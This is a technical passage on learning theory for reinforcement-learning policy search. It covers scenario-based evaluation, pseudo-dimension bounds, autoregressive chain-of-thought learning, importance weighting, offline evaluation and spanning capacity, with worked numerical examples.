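The required number of scenarios is then polynomial in d, 1/ε, the effective horizon, the dimensions of the state and the random input, and the logarithms of the Lipschitz constants.

The bound depends on B only through its logarithm, although an error can grow by a factor of B at every step. Suppose a representative reproduces a policy's one-step dynamics to within α. After H steps, the states reached under the policy and its representative differ by at most α(1 + B + … + B^{H−1}). If B is greater than 1, α must be exponentially small in H to keep this difference small. But the logarithm of the covering number grows only with ln(1/α), which is then roughly proportional to H ln B. Exponential error growth therefore adds only a factor linear in H to the sample size.

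In the counterexample, the reward changes abruptly whenever the random number crosses the edge of an interval, so no Lipschitz constant exists. Deterministic jumping policies with a distance threshold also violate the Lipschitz condition, but they have only two actions, so the first theorem covers them.

### Two tests of PEGASUS

Ng and Jordan tested how much the simulator matters in a five-by-five gridworld. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. It can see which neighbouring squares contain walls but not its own position, and it has eight possible observations. A policy chooses one of four directions for each observation, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 policies. A move goes in a random direction 20% of the time. The horizon was 100 steps and the discount factor was 0.99. They evaluated every policy on each set of scenarios and averaged the results over 10,000 trials.

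In the ordinary simulator, a given random number has the same effect everywhere, such as pushing the agent to the left. The second simulator first scrambles the number with a hash function that differs for every combination of state and action. The transition probabilities stay the same, but the same random number now has unrelated effects across states and actions.

A surprisingly small number of scenarios led to good policies with the ordinary simulator, but the same number led to worse ones with the hashed simulator. The finite-class bound requires 2,956 scenarios in both cases for an error of 5% of the range of returns, with δ = 0.05. In the ordinary simulator, policies that behave similarly get similar returns on the same scenario, which makes the union bound loose. Hashing removes much of this similarity in returns.

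The second experiment used a bicycle simulator by Randløv and Alstrøm. The goal was 1 km away, and the policy had continuous control over the torque on the handlebars and the position of the rider's centre of gravity. Each was a smooth function of a weighted sum of 15 features, so there were 30 weights. Ng and Jordan used only 30 scenarios, a horizon of 500 steps and a discount factor of 0.998, with extra rewards for progress towards the goal. They trained ten policies and tested each on 50 rides. The median distances ridden to the goal ranged from 0.995 to 1.07 km. Distances slightly under 1 km were possible because the goal had some width. Randløv and Alstrøm's learning method had produced routes of about 7 km.

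No uniform bound explains this success. Even for a single fixed policy, Hoeffding's inequality with 30 scenarios guarantees the average return only to within about a quarter of the range of returns. The evidence that the policies were good comes from the 500 test rides.

### Counting arithmetic operations

Assuming smoothness excludes some simple tasks. For example, suppose the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and some noise. If Π contains policies with arbitrarily steep responses to the state, no single Lipschitz constant covers them all. *Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2006) replaces the smoothness assumption with a limit on computation.

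Their theorem assumes that a policy has d real-valued parameters and that three programs compute the action, the next state and the reward. Each program may use at most τ steps, where a step is an addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or comparison of real numbers. The programs can also read random numbers. Simulating an episode of H steps and adding up the discounted rewards then takes at most 6τH operations. From this, a theorem by Goldberg and Jerrum gives a bound on the pseudo-dimension of the returns:

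pseudo-dimension ≤ 4d(6τH + 3).

The proof counts regions in parameter space. Every comparison in the program tests the sign of an expression built from the parameters by arithmetic. Each operation can at most double the degree of the polynomials involved, and each comparison can at most double the number of branches. On a fixed sample, the boundaries between outcomes therefore divide the d-dimensional parameter space into regions. The logarithm of the number of regions grows only in proportion to d times the number of operations, apart from a logarithmic term in the sample size. Repeating the policy H times multiplies the number of operations by H and therefore the bound by about H. Cheng and Basu use the same kind of region count for branch-and-cut.

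The required number of scenarios grows linearly with the number of parameters. Bartlett and Tewari describe it as independent of the dimension of the state, but this dimension usually affects τ. For example, updating the state under linear dynamics with n state variables takes on the order of n² operations. When there are finitely many states and actions, binary search can find the next state in a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the numbers of states and actions, so the theorem also covers discrete environments that are not smooth.

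It also excludes the problematic classes discussed earlier. The constant-policy counterexample does not qualify because no fixed number of comparisons can check whether a number lies in one of arbitrarily many intervals. The one-parameter class built from sin(ωx) does not qualify either, because no bounded sequence of arithmetic operations computes the sine for all inputs.

The constants in the bound are very large. For example, a policy that compares a weighted sum of 100 features with zero takes 200 operations. If the dynamics and reward also take at most 200 operations each, H = 100, the total return is between 0 and 1, and ε = δ = 0.05, the explicit version of the bound requires about 80 trillion scenarios. If the policy chooses between two actions, counting action patterns requires about 26.7 million scenarios. The computation theorem is useful mainly because it also covers continuous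 actions.

### A policy class that no sample can handle

Bartlett and Tewari show that no proof can rely on the dimension of Π alone, without any condition on the dynamics or computation. Their first example has states between −1 and 1, and the reward at each step equals the current state. An action adds a number to the state, so a policy can move the agent directly from s to any chosen state f(s). After two steps the agent is at f(f(s)).

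For every finite set T of numbers between 0 and 1, the class contains a policy with the following function f:

- From any negative state, move to −1.
- From 0, stay at 0.
- From a positive state, usually move to a point just below 0. Near each number in T, the graph of f has a narrow spike whose tip touches 0, so the agent lands exactly on 0 if it starts at a number in T.

In one step from a positive state, all the policies have almost the same effect, moving the agent to 0 or slightly below it. The class is simple as measured by the fat-shattering dimension, which is defined like the pseudo-dimension except that functions must clear each threshold by a margin. This dimension is finite for every margin because the spikes become lower as their number grows, which keeps each function's total variation over positive states small. But the pseudo-dimension is infinite, because a threshold of exactly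 0 separates the numbers in T from all other positive states. Apart from the jump at 0, each function is Lipschitz with constant 1.

The second step turns the tiny difference into a large one. From exactly 0 the agent stays at 0, but from any point below 0 it moves to −1 and stays there. So f(f(s)) is 0 if s belongs to T and −1 otherwise. Composing f with itself once therefore gives an indicator of an arbitrary finite set, and the returns are as complicated as those of the memorising policies.

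Suppose the starting state comes from a hidden list of a million numbers, each equally likely, and the learner sees 1,000 draws. The best policy in the class has all million numbers in T and ends at 0 every time. The learner knows the dynamics and the rewards but has no information about the unseen numbers. If someone picked the list at random, a finite set chosen by the learner contains an unseen number with probability zero, so a new starting state lies in that set at most 0.1% of the time. A longer list makes this fraction as small as we like.

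Bartlett and Tewari prove that for any method of choosing a policy from the sample, some distribution of starting states leads to an expected loss, relative to the best policy in the class, of at least

γ²/(1 − γ) − 2ε₁,

where γ is the discount factor and ε₁ is a small constant that limits the height of the spikes. For γ = 0.9 and ε₁ = 0.01, the loss is at least 8.08. Ending at −1 from the second step onwards costs 8.1, so hardly any method can do worse.

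The second example has pseudo-dimension 1, so it satisfies a stronger condition than the first. Each finite set T has its own code, a small number with infinitely many binary digits. From a positive state, the policy moves to a negative number that alternates the digits of the state with the digits of the code. The next step, which is the same for all policies, separates the digits, recovers T from its code, and moves to 1 if the original state was in T and to 0 otherwise. The pseudo-dimension is 1 because any two policies differ only by a constant on positive states. After two steps, the class again produces the indicator of every finite set, and a similar lower bound holds.

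Both results apply to learners that must choose a policy from Π. A policy that moves to 1 from every state would outperform every policy in either class, but neither class contains it. The second example also needs states with unlimited precision. Bartlett and Tewari call the first example considerably less contrived.

### Policies that write before they answer

The digit trick has reappeared in recent work on language models, which often write out intermediate steps before an answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a predictor that, like a language model, reads the text so far and appends one token. It repeats this T times, and only the last token counts as the answer. In reinforcement learning terms, the predictor is a deterministic policy, the text is the state, the horizon is T, and the return is 1 if the final token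 is correct.

Joshi and colleagues show that if tokens can be arbitrary real numbers, the pseudo-dimension can jump from 1 to infinity in two steps. The first step encodes an infinite sequence of digits in a single number, and the second reads out the digit that the prompt specifies. This can't happen with two possible tokens, because the VC dimension of the final answers is then at most of order T times that of the one-step predictors. This factor of T matches the factor H in the two-action theorem.

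One of their constructions shows how the growth happens. Each predictor stores D secret bits, and there are D prompts. Given a prompt, the predictor writes out all its secret bits one by one and then repeats the bit that belongs to that prompt. If the text already contains bits that do not match its own, it writes 0. For a single prediction, the class has VC dimension 1, because only predictors that agree with the bits written so far can output a 1. After more than D steps, the final answers to the D prompts are the D secret bits, which can form any pattern, so the VC dimension is D.

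Joshi and colleagues also construct classes for which learning from final answers requires a number of examples proportional to T times the one-step VC dimension. The factor H in the two-action theorem therefore can't be removed in general. Allowing a different predictor at each step raises their upper bound only by a factor of about ln T, so using the same predictor at every step does not help much in the worst case.

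Many classes grow more slowly. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, prove that essentially every growth rate between constant and linear in T occurs for some class. They also prove that no dimension of the one-step class can both identify every class with sublinear growth and bound its rate. The one-step VC dimension can also overestimate the complexity. Joshi and colleagues give a class whose VC dimension falls from any chosen D to 0 after two steps. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives a similar example for predictors with random outputs, in which the first token can have arbitrarily complicated probabilities but every later token is 0.

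For linear threshold rules, which output 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits is large enough, the VC dimension of the final answers is at most of order d² for any T, because there are only about 2^(d²) such rules, up to a constant in the exponent. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions*, prove that it reaches this order once T is at least d². Their construction stores rows of labels as binary numbers in the weights and uses the repeated rule to extract the digits. The proven lower bound is d²/3024², which exceeds the one-step value of d only when d is above about 9 million, so the result is more informative about the rate of growth than about the VC dimension at practical values of d.

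Random outputs can make the final probabilities far more complicated. Doron-Arad and colleagues obtain a pseudo-dimension exponential in d when the probability of the next bit is a logistic function of the weighted sum. But the number of steps in their construction may be doubly exponential in d, and the relevant probabilities are very close to 1/2. A bound that permits an error of 0.05 need not account for such small differences.

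Hanneke and colleagues show that, if the one-step VC dimension is finite, the number of training examples needed no longer depends on T when every example includes the whole chain of tokens written by a correct predictor from the class. This result concerns imitating a correct predictor and does not bound the gap between sample average and value for every policy in the class.

### Smooth environments and parameters

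Wang and colleagues call a problem reparameterizable if its random inputs can be drawn before the episode, as in a deterministic simulator. They then assume that the dynamics, the policy and the reward are Lipschitz. How fast two nearby states move apart depends on the number

ν = L_state + L_action · L_policy.

L_state limits the direct effect of the current state on the next one, L_action limits the effect of the action on the next state, and L_policy limits how strongly the policy's action responds to the state. After t steps, a difference in the starting state has grown by a factor of at most ν^t.

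The return is then also a Lipschitz function of the policy's parameters. If there is no discounting and all the other Lipschitz constants equal 1, the return's Lipschitz constant β is the sum of (ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1) over all time steps. For policies with m bounded parameters, trained on n episodes, Wang and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity by a constant times β√(m/n). This bound grows exponentially with the episode length if ν is greater than 1.

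The exponential growth comes from this bound, not from the assumptions. Because the returns are bounded, we can cover the parameters as we did for softmax policies, with β in place of H. The sample size then depends on β only through ln β, as in Ng and Jordan's theorem. The table compares the two bounds for 100 parameters in a ball of radius 1, 100 transitions, returns between 0 and 1, and ε = δ = 0.05. The third column leaves out the unspecified constant in the Rademacher bound.

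| ν | β | Draws from β√(m/n) | Draws from a single cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 910 | 33 billion | 986,000 |
| 1.0 | 5,050 | 1 trillion | 1.12 million |
| 1.1 | 1.5 million | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.58 million |
| 2.0 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10⁶⁵ | 6.04 million |

Even when differences can double at every step, a few million draws are enough for a uniform bound. Finding a good policy can still be hard. If β is 10³⁰, a tiny change in the weights may change the return completely, so the gradient gives little guidance. In simulations, Wang and colleagues found training unstable even though the program had full access to the dynamics and could differentiate through them.

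The smoothness theorem usually doesn't cover environments with discrete states. Wang and colleagues show how to reparameterize these environments by adding random noise to the logarithm of each state's probability and moving to the state with the highest total. This reproduces the correct probabilities, but an arbitrarily small change in the policy can change which state has the highest total. The coupling bound still applies, but only to the policy's value.

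Their simulations give limited support to the link between smoothness and generalization. They trained neural-network policies on 128 episodes of 128 steps and varied a temperature parameter, with higher temperatures making the policy's output smoother. From the lowest to the highest temperature, their estimate of the policy's steepness fell by a factor of 67, from 2.2 million to 33,000, but the average generalization gap fell only from 0.554 to 0.471. In a separate test, the gap was 0.204 for policies with 65,600 parameters and 0.418 for policies with about 1.1 million. A bound proportional to √m, where m is the number of parameters, would allow a fourfold increase, but the gap only roughly doubled, and it did not rise at every intermediate size.

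The accumulation of errors was much clearer when the test environment differed from the training environment. A shift of size 1,000 in the starting state left the gap at 0.532, but a shift of the same size in every transition raised it to 73,300. The sampling bound does not account for such errors, and a finer cover cannot remove them.

### Stable dynamics

Many physical systems damp disturbances instead of amplifying them. Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, analyse how this affects the number of samples a policy needs to learn from an expert. With Lipschitz constants alone, the bound on the distance between the expert's path and the learner's path grows exponentially with the number of steps T. In a contracting system, two paths that receive the same inputs approach each other at a geometric rate, so the effect of an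 early mistake fades.

If the system is contracting under the expert's control and the learner searches only among policies with the same kind of stability, the required number of trajectories is of order q/ε², where q is the effective number of parameters. This number does not depend on the horizon T, even though ε limits the sum of the differences between the expert's and learner's actions over all T steps. For a sum that can grow with T, Hoeffding's inequality would normally require a sample that grows with T².

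Tu and colleagues also cover systems whose paths converge more slowly. In one example, a parameter p controls how weakly the system pulls small deviations back towards zero. For p = 1, the bound on the required number of trajectories grows as T³/ε⁴, so doubling the horizon T multiplies it by eight. As p approaches 0, it approaches the bound for the contracting case. They assume that the policy class contains the expert and that the designer can enforce the stability constraint. Experiments with a simple system and a simulated four-legged robot agreed with the predicted effect of stability.

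Stability depends on the policy as well as the environment. A bicycle falls over without a rider's corrections but can be stable under a good controller. In the formula for ν, an action can't reduce the growth, because Lipschitz constants measure the size of each effect but not its direction. A controller that pushes the state back towards its target increases ν just as much as one that pushes it away. Stability conditions apply to the combined system of policy and environment and can distinguish between the two controllers.

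### Policies that act on images

*Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* extends the reparameterized analysis to agents that take camera images as input. An encoder turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, and the policy acts on that list. The encoder's Lipschitz constant multiplies the policy's in the formula for ν, so an encoder that amplifies small differences between images makes states diverge faster in the bound.

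The main theorem concerns a fixed policy and a test environment with visual distractions, such as a different background colour. It bounds the change in expected return with three terms, which account for changes in the starting state, the dynamics and the encoder's output. The first two terms contain powers of ν. The third does not, and is proportional to the largest change the distraction causes in the encoder's output. The paper therefore recommends training encoders whose output stays the same when irrelevant parts of the image change, and reports supporting experiments on a standard set of simulated control tasks.

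The derivation of the third term compares the rewards of the two policies' actions along the same sequence of states. In a real test, a distraction that changes an action also changes the next state. Under the paper's Lipschitz assumptions, this has the same effect as a small change in the dynamics at every step, so it adds a term that contains powers of ν. The extra term stays moderate if the system is stable, but in an unstable system, a background that slightly alters each action could eventually change the whole episode, even if the encoder's output never changes by much.

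## Judging one policy with data collected by another

Every bound so far assumes that all policies are evaluated on the same environment draws. Trajectory trees and stored random numbers make this possible in a simulator. In a hospital, or for a robot in a changing wind, each episode happens only once, under the policy in use at the time.

A recorded episode is direct evidence only about policies that would have taken the same actions in it. Peshkin and Mukherjee point out that two policies may have no possible episode in common.

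Running a million policies separately took 3.5 billion episodes at ε = 0.05, and an infinite class would take infinitely many. Running only the representatives in a cover makes the number of episodes finite but still impractically large, since the cover for linear softmax policies with 100 weights could have 10⁵³⁸ members.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting, which handled the hospital's single decisions, can also use whole episodes collected by one policy, μ, to estimate the value of another policy, π. Let τ be a trajectory, the full record of an episode's states, actions and rewards. Leaving aside randomness in the rewards, its probability under π is

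P(τ | π) = P(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(a_H|s_H).

The factors written with P belong to the environment, and the learner usually doesn't know them. But they are the same under μ, so they cancel when we divide one probability by the other. What remains is the importance weight:

w(τ) = [π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(a_H|s_H)] / [μ(a₁|s₁) · … · μ(a_H|s_H)].

The learner can compute this weight from the two policies alone. Peshkin and Mukherjee show that the same cancellation works when the agent sees only observations, not the underlying states. To estimate V(π), we multiply the return of each recorded episode by its weight and average the results.

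The estimate is unbiased if μ gives a positive probability to every action that π might take. Each trajectory occurs in the data with probability P(τ | μ), and multiplying by the weight turns this into P(τ | π). The expected weighted return is therefore the expected return under π.

The drawback is that the weighted return can have high variance. Its expected square is E_μ[w²R²], which equals E_π[wR²], so for returns between 0 and 1 it can be as large as the largest weight. Suppose μ chooses uniformly among A actions at every step and π is deterministic. An episode in which all H actions agree with π has weight A^H, and every other episode has weight 0. For two actions and 20 steps, A^H is 1,048,576. If we record that many episodes, on average one of them agrees with π at every step. With probability 37% none does, and the estimate is 0 however good π is.

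Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, gives a uniform bound for a finite class under uniform random actions:

N ≥ (2 + 2ε/3) · A^H · ln(2|Π|/δ) / ε².

For ε = δ = 0.05 and H = 20, evaluating a single policy with another policy's data takes about 3.1 billion episodes, although running it directly would take 738. Evaluating a million policies takes about 15 billion, less than five times as many, because they all reuse the same data. But the factor A^H is so large that, for horizons of 18 steps or more, testing the million policies separately takes fewer episodes in total.

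An infinite policy class adds little to this difficulty. A deterministic policy's estimate depends only on the actions it chooses at the NH recorded decision points. If there are two actions and the class has VC dimension d, its policies produce at most (eNH/d)^d different action patterns at those points, so d ln(eNH/d) replaces ln|Π|, up to constants.

Peshkin and Mukherjee instead use a cover. They consider two actions and stochastic policies that give each action a probability of at least c, so no weight exceeds 2^H(1 − c)^H, which is about 127,000 for c = 0.1 and H = 20. In their theorem, they multiply this bound on the weights by the sum of ln(1/δ) and the logarithm of the covering number, and by V_max/ε, where V_max is the largest possible return.

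The linear dependence on 1/ε can't be right in general, because even estimating the bias of a coin to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. The proof divides the variance by N one time too many. Correcting this gives (V_max/ε)² and leaves the rest of the bound unchanged. Peshkin and Mukherjee also use McDiarmid's inequality to give a weaker bound, which has the correct dependence on ε but squares the largest weight.

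### Better data and smaller weights

Uniform random actions are a poor choice if the class contains only certain kinds of behaviour. We can instead pick a representative uniformly at random from a cover of size 𝒩 at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. Every trajectory is then at least 1/𝒩 times as likely in the data as under any representative. If each policy's log-probabilities differ from its representative's by at most 1/H at every step, no importance weight exceeds e𝒩.

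Peshkin and Mukherjee derive a sharper version from results on predicting sequences. For classes with k smoothly varying parameters, a suitable data-collecting policy keeps the weights to about H^(k/2), apart from constants. In one example, each policy ignores the state and takes the first of two actions with its own fixed probability θ. The best data-collecting policy gives each sequence of actions a probability proportional to its highest probability under any θ. For 20 steps, no weight exceeds 6.3, whereas weights can reach about a million if the data-collecting policy chooses actions uniformly.

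A bound polynomial in the horizon H can be larger than one exponential in H. With k = 100 parameters and H = 100 steps, H^(k/2) is 10¹⁰⁰, whereas 2^H is about 10³⁰.

If the data already exist, we can clip the weights by replacing every weight above a cap M with M. The expected square of the clipped weighted return is at most M, so M replaces A^H in the sample size. Clipping also biases the estimate, which on average falls short of V(π) by at most the probability that π produces a trajectory whose weight exceeds M.

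Clipping adds little bias when large weights are rare under π. If 99% of π's episodes have weights of at most 10 and the rest have weights of up to 10,000, clipping at 10 adds at most 0.01 of bias. Clipping doesn't help with uniform data and deterministic policies, because every nonzero weight is A^H. In the example with 20 steps, a cap of 1,000 would shrink every estimate to about a thousandth of its unclipped value. Clipping also favours policies that resemble μ, since it lowers the estimates of policies that often behave in ways rarely seen in the data. A uniform bound on clipped estimates has to include the bias from clipping.

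Another option is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Peshkin and Mukherjee describe this weighted estimator as biased but consistent, with lower variance in small samples. If π is deterministic and the data were collected by choosing actions uniformly at random, the estimate is the average return of the episodes whose actions agree with π, so the data must still include some such episodes.

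### Coverage

Importance weights compare whole trajectories, but we can also compare how often individual situations occur. Coverage is the degree to which the data include the situations that another policy would reach. Li measures it by the concentrability coefficient, which compares the probability that a policy reaches a state-action pair at a given step with the pair's probability in the data. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the first probability to the second across all policies in Π, steps and state-action pairs, so a small value means good coverage.

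Coverage can be good even when trajectory weights are very large. Suppose there are ten states and the environment moves to a random one after every step, whatever the agent does. If μ picks one of two actions at random, each state-action pair has probability 1/20 in the data and at most 1/10 under any policy. The coefficient is therefore 2 for every horizon H, while the largest trajectory weight is 2^H.

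To take advantage of good coverage, a method has to combine pieces of different episodes. If one episode reaches a state and another shows what happens after a certain action there, together they show what would happen under a policy that no recorded episode followed from start to finish. This requires the state to contain everything relevant to the future and states to recur in the data.

### Estimating the environment when there are few states

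Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combine episodes by estimating the environment itself. They assume S states, A actions and a fixed set of recorded episodes. Their method works as follows:

1. For each step, state and action, count how often each next state followed. The fractions are the estimated transition probabilities.
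2. Average the recorded rewards for the same step, state and action.
3. For any policy π, start from the recorded distribution of starting states and calculate forward through the estimated environment. The expected total reward is the estimate of V(π).

The first two steps don't involve π, so a single estimated environment can evaluate every policy. The data must cover every state that some policy could reach, because a uniform bound applies to all policies and the data contain no information about rewards in states that no episode visited. The bounds also depend on d_m, the smallest positive probability of any state-action pair at any step in the data. Learning a good policy can require less coverage, because the data then only need to include the states that an optimal policy visits.

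Yin and colleagues allow rewards of up to 1 per step, so returns can be as large as H. The table lists their bounds and the equivalent bounds after dividing all returns by H. It omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Policies covered | Episodes, returns up to H | Episodes, returns up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy | H²/(d_m ε²) | 1/(d_m ε²) |
| All deterministic policies | H³S/(d_m ε²) | HS/(d_m ε²) |
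| All policies, including stochastic ones | H⁴S/(d_m ε²) | H²S/(d_m ε²) |
| Policies close to the best one in the estimated environment | H³/(d_m ε²) | H/(d_m ε²) |

For deterministic policies, Yin and colleagues use the ordinary union bound. A policy chooses one of A actions for each of S states at each of H steps, so there are A^(HS) policies, and the logarithm of that number is HS ln A. With 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, there are about 10¹²⁰⁴ policies. If every state-action pair has probability d_m = 1/400 in the data, HS/(d_m ε²) is 320 million for ε = 0.05. Importance weighting with uniform actions would have a leading factor of about 10¹⁸.

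The bound for deterministic policies also covers the infinite class of stochastic policies, so they don't need their separate theorem, which has an extra factor of H. Before an episode starts, we could draw an action for every state and step with the probabilities that the stochastic policy prescribes, then follow the resulting deterministic policy. An episode visits only one state at each step, so it uses each drawn action at most once. The episodes therefore have the same distribution as under the stochastic policy, both in the true environment and in the estimated one. This makes the error for a stochastic policy a weighted average of the errors for deterministic policies, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The class of policies that toss a biased coin to choose between two others was harmless for the same reason.

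Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that evaluating every policy takes more data than finding a good one. They assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step and that returns can be as large as H. Any method that relies on an estimated model of the environment needs on the order of H²S/(d_m ε²) episodes to evaluate all deterministic policies. Evaluating only the policies close to the best one in the estimated model takes H²/(d_m ε²) episodes, up to logarithmic factors, which is enough to find a near-optimal policy.

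The extra factor S arises because the estimated probability of each next state is slightly too high or too low. Some policies do well from the states with overestimated probabilities and badly from the others, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. Rademacher complexity similarly measures how closely the best-matching member of a class fits random noise.

The method becomes impractical when there are many states, as for an agent that sees camera images and may never see the same image twice. If every state is accessible at every step, d_m is at most 1/(SA), so even the bound for one policy grows with the number of states.

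### Spanning capacity

When there are too many states to model, a guarantee that holds in every environment must rely on the structure of the policy class. Jia and colleagues ask which classes of deterministic policies let a learner find a policy within ε of the best in the class, whatever the environment. They scale returns to between 0 and 1. Their lower bounds also apply to uniform evaluation, because accurate estimates of every policy's value would identify a near-best policy.

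They start from a known negative result. For some policy class, any learner needs on the order of

min{A^H, |Π|, SA} / ε²

samples, even with a generative model. Three simple methods nearly achieve this. Importance weighting takes about A^H/ε² episodes, separate tests take |Π|/ε², and algorithms for small state spaces take HSA/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

This lower bound holds for some policy classes but not all. The singleton class, for example, is much easier. It has K states at each step and two actions, 0 and 1. Each policy takes action 1 only in its own special state at one particular step, and action 0 everywhere else. If K is large, the minimum above is 2^H. But every policy takes action 1 at most once per episode, so choosing actions uniformly at random wastes almost all the data.

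We can collect data better with H + 1 simple policies. One always takes action 0, and each of the others takes action 1 at one fixed step, whatever the state. Before each episode, we pick one of them at random. Any trajectory that a singleton policy can produce matches exactly one of these policies, so the trajectory's weight is H + 1. For H = 20, the largest weight falls from about a million to 21, and evaluating a million singleton policies takes about 299,000 episodes instead of 15 billion.

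Jia and colleagues measure this kind of simplicity by the spanning capacity, ℭ(Π). This is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in Π can together reach at one step of a deterministic environment, where the maximum is taken over all such environments and steps. It depends only on the policy class and never exceeds min{A^H, |Π|, SA}.

Each singleton policy takes action 1 at one special state and action 0 everywhere else. It can therefore leave the path of the always-0 policy only at its special state, and it takes only action 0 afterwards. At most one new path branches off at each step, so the spanning capacity is H + 1. If policies may take action 1 in up to ℓ special states, the spanning capacity grows as H^ℓ.

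A large spanning capacity ℭ(Π) makes learning hard because the learner may have to find one rewarding state-action pair among many. This happens when the reward is on a single reachable pair, in the environment and at the step that give the largest count. Each episode visits only one pair at that step, so the learner has to search through about ℭ(Π) pairs. With noisy rewards, the search takes on the order of ℭ(Π)/ε² samples.

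A policy class can have a small VC dimension but a large spanning capacity, as with threshold policies. Number the states from 1 to K and let policy i take action 1 in every state numbered i or higher. The VC dimension is 1, the same as for singletons, but the spanning capacity is min{K, 2^H} when K is a power of two. The environment that achieves this uses a binary search. It starts in a middle state, where a policy's action depends on whether its threshold lies above or below, then moves to the middle of the corresponding half and repeats. Each step splits the remaining policies in two, until every policy has its own path or the episode ends.

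The jumping policies from earlier are threshold policies with infinitely many possible distances, so their spanning capacity is 2^H. With 20 steps, any learner needs on the order of 2²⁰/ε² samples in some environment, or about 420 million for ε = 0.05. Trajectory trees therefore can't avoid an exponential number of simulator calls for this class if the guarantee must hold in every environment. Linear policies with only two features also have exponential spanning capacity, and so does every class that contains them. But few real tasks present obstacles in the order of a binary search, so these classes may be much easier to learn in practice.

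### Bounds for infinite classes with a generative model

With a generative model, the spanning capacity nearly determines the number of samples. Jia and colleagues prove that on the order of

H · ℭ(Π) · ln(|Π|/δ) / ε²

simulator calls are enough and that ℭ(Π) · ln(1/δ)/ε² are necessary. The upper bound comes from trajectory trees that leave out every branch no policy in Π would follow. A tree then needs at most H · ℭ(Π) calls. For a million singleton policies and 20 steps, this is at most 420 calls per tree, or 1.5 million for the 3,501 trees, compared with 7.3 billion calls for full trees.

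For infinite classes, the Natarajan dimension d replaces ln|Π|. The proof counts action patterns as it does for full trees, but N pruned trees contain at most N · H · ℭ(Π) reachable states. The logarithm of the number of patterns therefore grows only with the logarithm of the spanning capacity, instead of linearly with H. Suppose the singleton class has infinitely many states and d = 1. For H = 20 and ε = δ = 0.05, the second-sample bound requires about 75,000 pruned trees, which take at most 31 million simulator calls in total. Full trees would take about 211 billion calls.

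Up to logarithmic factors, the results for infinite classes are:

- **Enough:** H · ℭ(Π) · (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² simulator calls.
- **Necessary:** (ℭ(Π) + d/H) · ln(1/δ) / ε² simulator calls.

The d/H term comes from placing an ordinary classification problem at a single step. Some step contains at least d/H states from a shattered set, and the learner must find the right action for each.

The upper bound multiplies the two measures of complexity, while the lower bound adds them. For H = 20, a spanning capacity of 1,000 and a Natarajan dimension of 100, the leading factors are 2 million and 1,005. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a stronger lower bound could contain the product. Both measures matter because a class can have a small spanning capacity and still memorise the actions for arbitrarily many starting states.

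### Why ordinary episodes are not enough

A generative model lets the learner return to a state and try another action. With ordinary episodes, the learner must start again each time and may never see that state again. If the transitions are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, the learner can return to any state by repeating the actions that led there, so the same bounds in terms of spanning capacity hold for ordinary episodes, even if the rewards are random.

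With random transitions, a small spanning capacity no longer guarantees efficient learning. Jia and colleagues construct classes of about 1/ε^ℓ policies with a spanning capacity of at most order H^(4ℓ+2). For these classes, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε^ℓ episodes, or about one per policy, provided this number is below 2^(H/3). Therefore, no polynomial in H, 1/ε and the spanning capacity bounds the number of episodes needed for all these classes.

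The proof uses combination locks, which are chains of states where only the right sequence of actions leads to a better reward. Each episode begins at one of 2^(2H) locks, chosen at random. In a fraction ε of the locks, following the best policy to the end gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4. Any other sequence in those locks, and every sequence in the remaining locks, gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. The agent learns very little from a single visit, because the reward is noisy and the states look the same whether or not it has made a mistake.

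The learner would have to try the same lock many times, which a generative model allows. For 20 steps there are about a trillion locks, so even after 100,000 episodes the learner will probably not have seen any lock twice. The learner also finds out little about one lock from data on another, because any two policies in the class differ on a large share of the states. Jia and colleagues use a probabilistic argument to prove that suitable classes exist, but they do not construct one.

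### The sunflower condition

Singletons remain easy to learn from ordinary episodes because a few simple policies can produce all their trajectories. The sunflower condition generalises this property. A class Π satisfies it with parameters m and D if there are m core policies and each policy in Π has a set of at most D special states, called its petal. Any stretch of a policy's trajectory that doesn't enter a special state after its first step must agree with one of the core policies. For singletons, the H + 1 simple policies form the core and each petal contains one state.

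Jia and colleagues give an algorithm, POPLER, for classes that satisfy this condition and have a small spanning capacity. It evaluates all policies together:

1. Run randomly chosen core policies from the start. Importance weights then estimate how each policy in Π moves from the start to its special states, and how much reward it collects on the way. No weight exceeds m.
2. If a policy reaches one of its special states with a probability above about ε/D, go back there by running that policy repeatedly. Each time it arrives, continue with a random core policy.
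3. Ignore special states that a policy reaches less often. There are at most D of them for each policy, so this changes its estimated value by at most about ε.
4. For each policy, combine the estimated transitions between its special states into a small model and calculate the policy's value from it.

The spanning capacity limits how often the second step can happen. Each special state that needs its own data is reachable with probability at least about ε/D, and these probabilities sum to at most ℭ(Π) at any one step. So there are at most on the order of H · D · ℭ(Π)/ε such states, even if the petals of all policies together contain far more.

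Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs

( 1/ε² + H · D⁶ · ℭ(Π)/ε⁴ ) · m² · ln(|Π|/δ)

episodes. For infinite classes, a term of order D + d replaces ln|Π|, where d is again the Natarajan dimension. The bound is polynomial but can be very loose. For a million singleton policies with 20 steps and ε = δ = 0.05, it is about 500 billion episodes before constants, compared with 299,000 for direct importance weighting.

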